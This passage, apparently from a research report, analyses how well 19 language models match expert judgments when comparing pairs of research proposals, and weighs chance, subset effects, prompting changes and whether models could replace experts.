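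The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the label on 60% of pairs, and the worst matched it on 41%. The 60% may be partly luck. With 92 pairs, a guessing model's score has a standard error of 5.2 points, and the best of 19 independent guessing models would score about 60% on average. The 19 real scores average 52% with a standard deviation of 5 points, which is also what guessing would produce. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, which is a sign of some real ability, but that gain is no more than two standard errors.

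The evidence that models in general fell short of the experts is therefore stronger than the evidence that the best model did. Four proposals each appear in ten pairs, so how a model rates those four can change its score considerably. On the 52 pairs that include none of the four, the human estimate falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, a gap that chance could explain.

Some of the models' errors came from giving too much weight to the question the proposals answered. The instructions told both researchers and models to judge the proposals themselves, not how well they answered the question. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. The sample is small, but the result suggests that better prompting could close part of the gap.

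The allowance determines whether a 17-point shortfall rules out replacing the experts. In the single-expert version of Calderon and colleagues' test, a model and other people compete to match that expert's labels. If the true rates were 77% and 60%, d would be 0.17, within the recommended allowance of 0.2 for replacing experts. A model this far behind would probably fail with 92 pairs because the margin of error is too wide, but it could pass with well over a thousand. Someone choosing which safety research to fund might reasonably want a smaller allowance, since a poor choice could waste months of work.
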